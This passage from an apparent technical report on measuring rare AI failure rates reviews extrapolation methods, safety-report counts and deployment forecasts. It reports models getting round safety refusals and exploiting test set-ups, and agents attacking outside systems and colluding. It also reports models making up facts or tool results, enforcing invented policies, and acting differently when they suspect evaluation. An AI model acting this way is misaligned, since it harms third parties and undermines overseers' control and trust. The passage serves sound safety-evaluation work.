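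| Task and fine-tuning step | Failure rate, direct count | ALE ÷ count | Reweighted ÷ count | Programs also seen when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File conversion, step 9 | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 12% |
| File conversion, step 8 | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| Encryption, step 7 | 0.39% | 5.0 | 1.3 | 90% |
| Encryption, step 10 | 0.012% | 1.3 | 0.01 | 0% |

In the file-conversion task, the fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe function for loading a file, so reversing the fine-tuning mainly brings back the unsafe one. But all eight programs that failed in the direct count for step 9 used the safe function. They failed the security test because they didn't catch an error, which doesn't show that they were unsafe. ALE was therefore mostly measuring a different failure. The estimate for step 8 was close to the direct count, but the amplified batch contained none of the five failing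 programs, so at least part of that agreement was probably luck.

In the encryption task, the failure rate didn't follow a straight line. It fell from 30% at the measuring point to 0.39% at step 7, faster than the line predicted, and then more slowly to 0.012% at step 10. The line's prediction was five times too high at step 7 but almost right at step 10. ALE had found no straight stretch for this task, so it used a simpler rule to choose λ*.

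ALE also gives no estimate if more than half of the batch fails. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after one task produced estimates 11 and 71 times too high. Counting those two estimates would make the result 37 of 43. The estimates also depend heavily on the measuring point. When the researchers increased λ* by 1 for 35 targets, only six estimates stayed within a factor of three.

### Failures that are never common on the path

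Both logit path extrapolation and ALE assume that the failures seen at high λ are the same ones that remain at low λ. Suppose that, on one prompt, the target model gives in to a harmful request once in 500,000 runs and makes an unrelated dangerous mistake once in 50,000. Safety training reduced the first failure but not the second. At a high λ, the first might occur in 10% of runs, while the second still occurs in one in 50,000. A batch of 1,000 runs would almost certainly contain only the first kind of failure, and extrapolating the line would give an estimate of one in 500,000, when the true combined rate is 11 times higher.

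The true curve flattens as it approaches one in 50,000, but that is far below the rates the evaluator can measure with such a batch. Reweighting the same batch would give the same wrong answer, so agreement between the two estimates is no evidence that nothing is missing. The problem is worse for a failure that the fine-tuning introduced, because increasing λ makes that failure even rarer.

Jones and colleagues' method has the same weakness with prompts, because it can forecast failures on prompts that resemble the riskiest ones in the test but not on a kind of prompt the test never included. Neither approach would detect a model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger phrase if the prompts don't include the phrase and the less safe version has the same trigger.

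Using several less safe versions with different training would reveal some of these failures, provided that each becomes common in at least one version. Running the target model directly doesn't depend on any path, but it requires the large number of runs that extrapolation was meant to avoid.

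## What published test counts and deployed systems show

Developers who publish failure rates mostly use direct sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues give three examples in which OpenAI models failed rarely or never: o1, a version of o4-mini trained not to scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative), and GPT-6 Astra. The conclusions such counts can support depend on the number of runs, which is sometimes missing, and on the test conditions.

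### Counts in safety reports

For its safety report on o1, OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o to check the model's answers, and the reasoning it wrote before them, for deception. GPT-4o flagged 180 of 102,443 answers to synthetic prompts, or 0.18% (95% interval 0.15% to 0.20%). OpenAI gives the rate as 0.17%. It attributes the answers to o1-preview in one sentence and to o1 in the next, so it isn't clear which version the figure describes.

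The interval is for the share of answers the judge flagged, a broader category than deceptive answers. In 91 of the 180 cases, the model left something out to comply with a policy that did not exist, such as a ban on helping with homework. In another 43, it made up information, usually references, and its reasoning suggested that it knew it was doing so. These 43 cases are 0.04% of the answers, with an interval of 0.03% to 0.06%.

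On a small set of deceptive and honest answers, the judge was 92% accurate. In the main test it raised 180 flags. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest answers there, it would have raised about 8,200, so its false-flag rate must have been far lower. Nobody knows how many cases it missed. It found no case in which the model deceived a user for any reason other than satisfying the request. Zero cases in 102,443 gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate of such deception, if the judge would have recognised every case.

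Reichherzer and colleagues cite a result of no misgrading in 2,800 runs for the anti-scheming o4-mini. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.11%, or about 1,070 failures in a million runs.

The third count comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a test of Auto-review, a feature of the coding tool Codex in which a second model blocks unsafe commands. Each run starts just after Auto-review has refused a command. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and in 0.3% it exploited a gap in the set-up. Astra never tried to get round it. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of runs, but Sol must have had at least 286, since one run in 285 would round to 0.4%. If Astra had only 286 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.0%.

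A missing run count matters less for comparing two models when one of them fails often. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier but unauthorised target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, but OpenAI again didn't report the number of runs. Even ten Astra runs without an attack would be convincing evidence that it does better than Sol, because a model with Sol's rate would avoid attacking in all ten only 0.03% of the time. But those ten runs would leave an upper bound of 26% on Astra's own rate.

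A zero in one test is also weak evidence about similar situations. When the obstacle was an access error or a content restriction instead of an Auto-review refusal, Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

Other results for Astra do have run counts. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees and had a monitor rate the severity of any misbehaviour. Level 3 is behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and level 4 is an action that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, checked whether Astra would falsify data labels in a simulated research task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, simulated hard hacking tests and counted runs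 in which Astra attacked targets outside the assignment. Where a test found no failures, the table gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Test of Astra | Failures | Runs | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks, level 3 or above | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Replayed coding tasks, level 4 | 0 | 54,218 | 0 | up to 0.0055% |
| False labels, ordinary instructions | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
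| False labels, harm of inaccurate data explained | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | up to 0.015% |
| Attacks outside the assignment, internet not mentioned | 60 | 499 | 12.0% | 9.3% to 15.2% |
| Attacks outside the assignment, internet explicitly off limits | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |

Clearer instructions reduced the number of attacks by a factor of 30, so neither interval is much use for predicting the attack rate under a differently worded assignment. Apollo's 10,000 runs likewise give a precise rate for only one simulated task.

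Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. In Apollo's tests, 41% to 51% of its answers, depending on the reasoning setting, included remarks about being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. In the replayed coding tasks, such remarks appeared in 9.6% of answers, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

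### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had seen such attacks in tests connected to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused to approve. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

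Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with an interval of 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs were independent. The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Runs | Failure rate | 95% interval, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 15% |
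| Five other models together | 0 | 44 | 0 | up to 6.6% |

AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. Dividing 19 by 122 would give a meaningless rate.

The 8.2% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI designed the test to measure the most the models could do. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. If one task in 100,000 in deployment matched these conditions and 8.2% of those tasks failed, they would add about eight failures per 10 million tasks. The test doesn't measure how often such conditions occur in deployment, or how often agents fail under other conditions.

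In a separate incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. This is the developer's own judgement, and testing safeguards against a known attack is easier than anticipating the next one.

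### Agents that fail together

The Hugging Face incident also shows how misleading it can be to assume that runs are independent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that some 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Treating the agents as independent gives a failure rate of 58%, with an interval of 55% to 61%. But they influenced one another, and another group might have produced no attack. If the whole group counts as one test, there was one failure in one test, and the interval for the probability that a group fails is 2.5% to 100%.

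A clean result would be just as misleading. If 1,200 independent agents all behave well, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.25%. If the agents always behave identically, the result counts as only one clean test, and the bound is 95%. Testing each agent in isolation wouldn't solve this, because an agent that never receives messages is in a different cell of the test space from one that does.

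Most dependence is weaker than this. Suppose an evaluator makes n runs in groups of m, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Each run is correlated with m − 1 others, so the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The runs are therefore as informative about the failure rate as

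n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. The table applies this to 1,200 runs.

| Correlation ρ | Effective runs, 12 groups of 100 | Effective runs, one group of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 603 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which an evaluator would hardly notice, removes half the information from groups of 100 and more than 90% from a single group of 1,200.

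AISI's runs were probably dependent too. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. If the correlation among the 43 Mythos runs was 0.1, they provided about as much information as eight independent runs, and the standard error of the 21% failure rate rises from 6 to 14 percentage points.

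The effective number of runs can't be used directly in the zero-failure formula, because different kinds of dependence can produce the same ρ. With 12 groups of 100 agents, ρ = 0.1 and no failures, the bound is 0.28% if each group has a 10% chance of acting as one and its agents are otherwise independent. That is barely above the 0.25% for independent runs, but other kinds of dependence with the same ρ give higher bounds. An evaluator who doesn't know how the agents influence each other can count each group as one test, which gives a bound of 22%. This bound holds for any dependence within groups, as long as the groups don't affect each other.

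### Conditions outside the assumed test space

AISI meant to test whether agents could solve a hard but solvable challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. It had not told them not to, because earlier experience had not suggested that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

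In terms of the running example, the evaluators assumed that the feature "the agent believes that a permitted solution exists" was always "yes". Clean tests with that feature set to "yes", however many they ran, would have provided no evidence about the cells where it is "no". The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

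Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent testing organisation disclosed similar unexpected cases on the same day as AISI, and that models had sometimes compromised outside systems.

The effect on a statistical bound is easy to calculate. If b is the upper bound on the failure rate within the assumed space, and a share w of real situations lies outside it, the overall failure rate can be as high as

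(1 − w)b + w.

Three million runs without a failure give an upper bound, b, of one in a million on the failure rate inside the assumed space. If w, the share of real situations outside that space, is one in 1,000, the overall bound is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher, and further runs inside the space hardly lower it. The evaluator can't estimate w from those runs and has to look at real use instead.

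### Forecasts compared with rates after release

Developers can reduce this problem by drawing their tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at OpenAI and checked their forecasts against what happened after release. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking labelled these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, it also labelled the new model's answers to real users.

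The main test covered GPT-5.4 and used about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. They came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The sample excluded business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files. The table compares some of the results with the simple assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. Rates are per 100,000 answers.

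| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

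Forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured later. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low and seven were too high. The worst forecast, for misuse of the browser as a calculator, was too low by a factor of 21. Chance can't plausibly explain an error that large. If the forecast used about 200,000 simulated answers, as many as the study's sample of GPT-5.2 conversations, it would have rested on about three failures. The upper end of its 95% interval would then be 4.4 per 100,000, well below the measured rate.

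To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations a second time. The user messages were then the same, but the largest errors remained. These errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live product, probably because the simulation generated answers through different software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

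The forecasts did no better overall than assuming no change. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score, which rewards giving a high probability to the observed counts, was slightly worse. They did better where behaviour changed most, beating the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

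The timing also weakens the test. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. They had not yet looked at the real rates, so the outcome couldn't have influenced the new forecasts. But only the March forecasts show what the method could do before release, and these did not significantly outperform either the no-change assumption or estimates from OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts.

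Comparing the forecast with the outcome tests whether the simulation reproduces the conditions of use. Agreement between them doesn't validate the judge, because the same judge labelled the answers before and after release. Other evidence also suggests that the simulation resembles real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

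The lowest rate after release in the GPT-5.4 comparison was 2.2 per 100,000, so the study offers no evidence about much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues also checked real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They found none, which under these assumptions rules out, with 95% confidence, only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 answers. They suggest a form of importance sampling for rarer failures but did not test it.

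Outside evaluators lack access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to study tails. For five OpenAI models, about 95% of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the rates in real use, although the conversations were two to three years old.

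The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges without tools, so it contains few situations where these failures occur.
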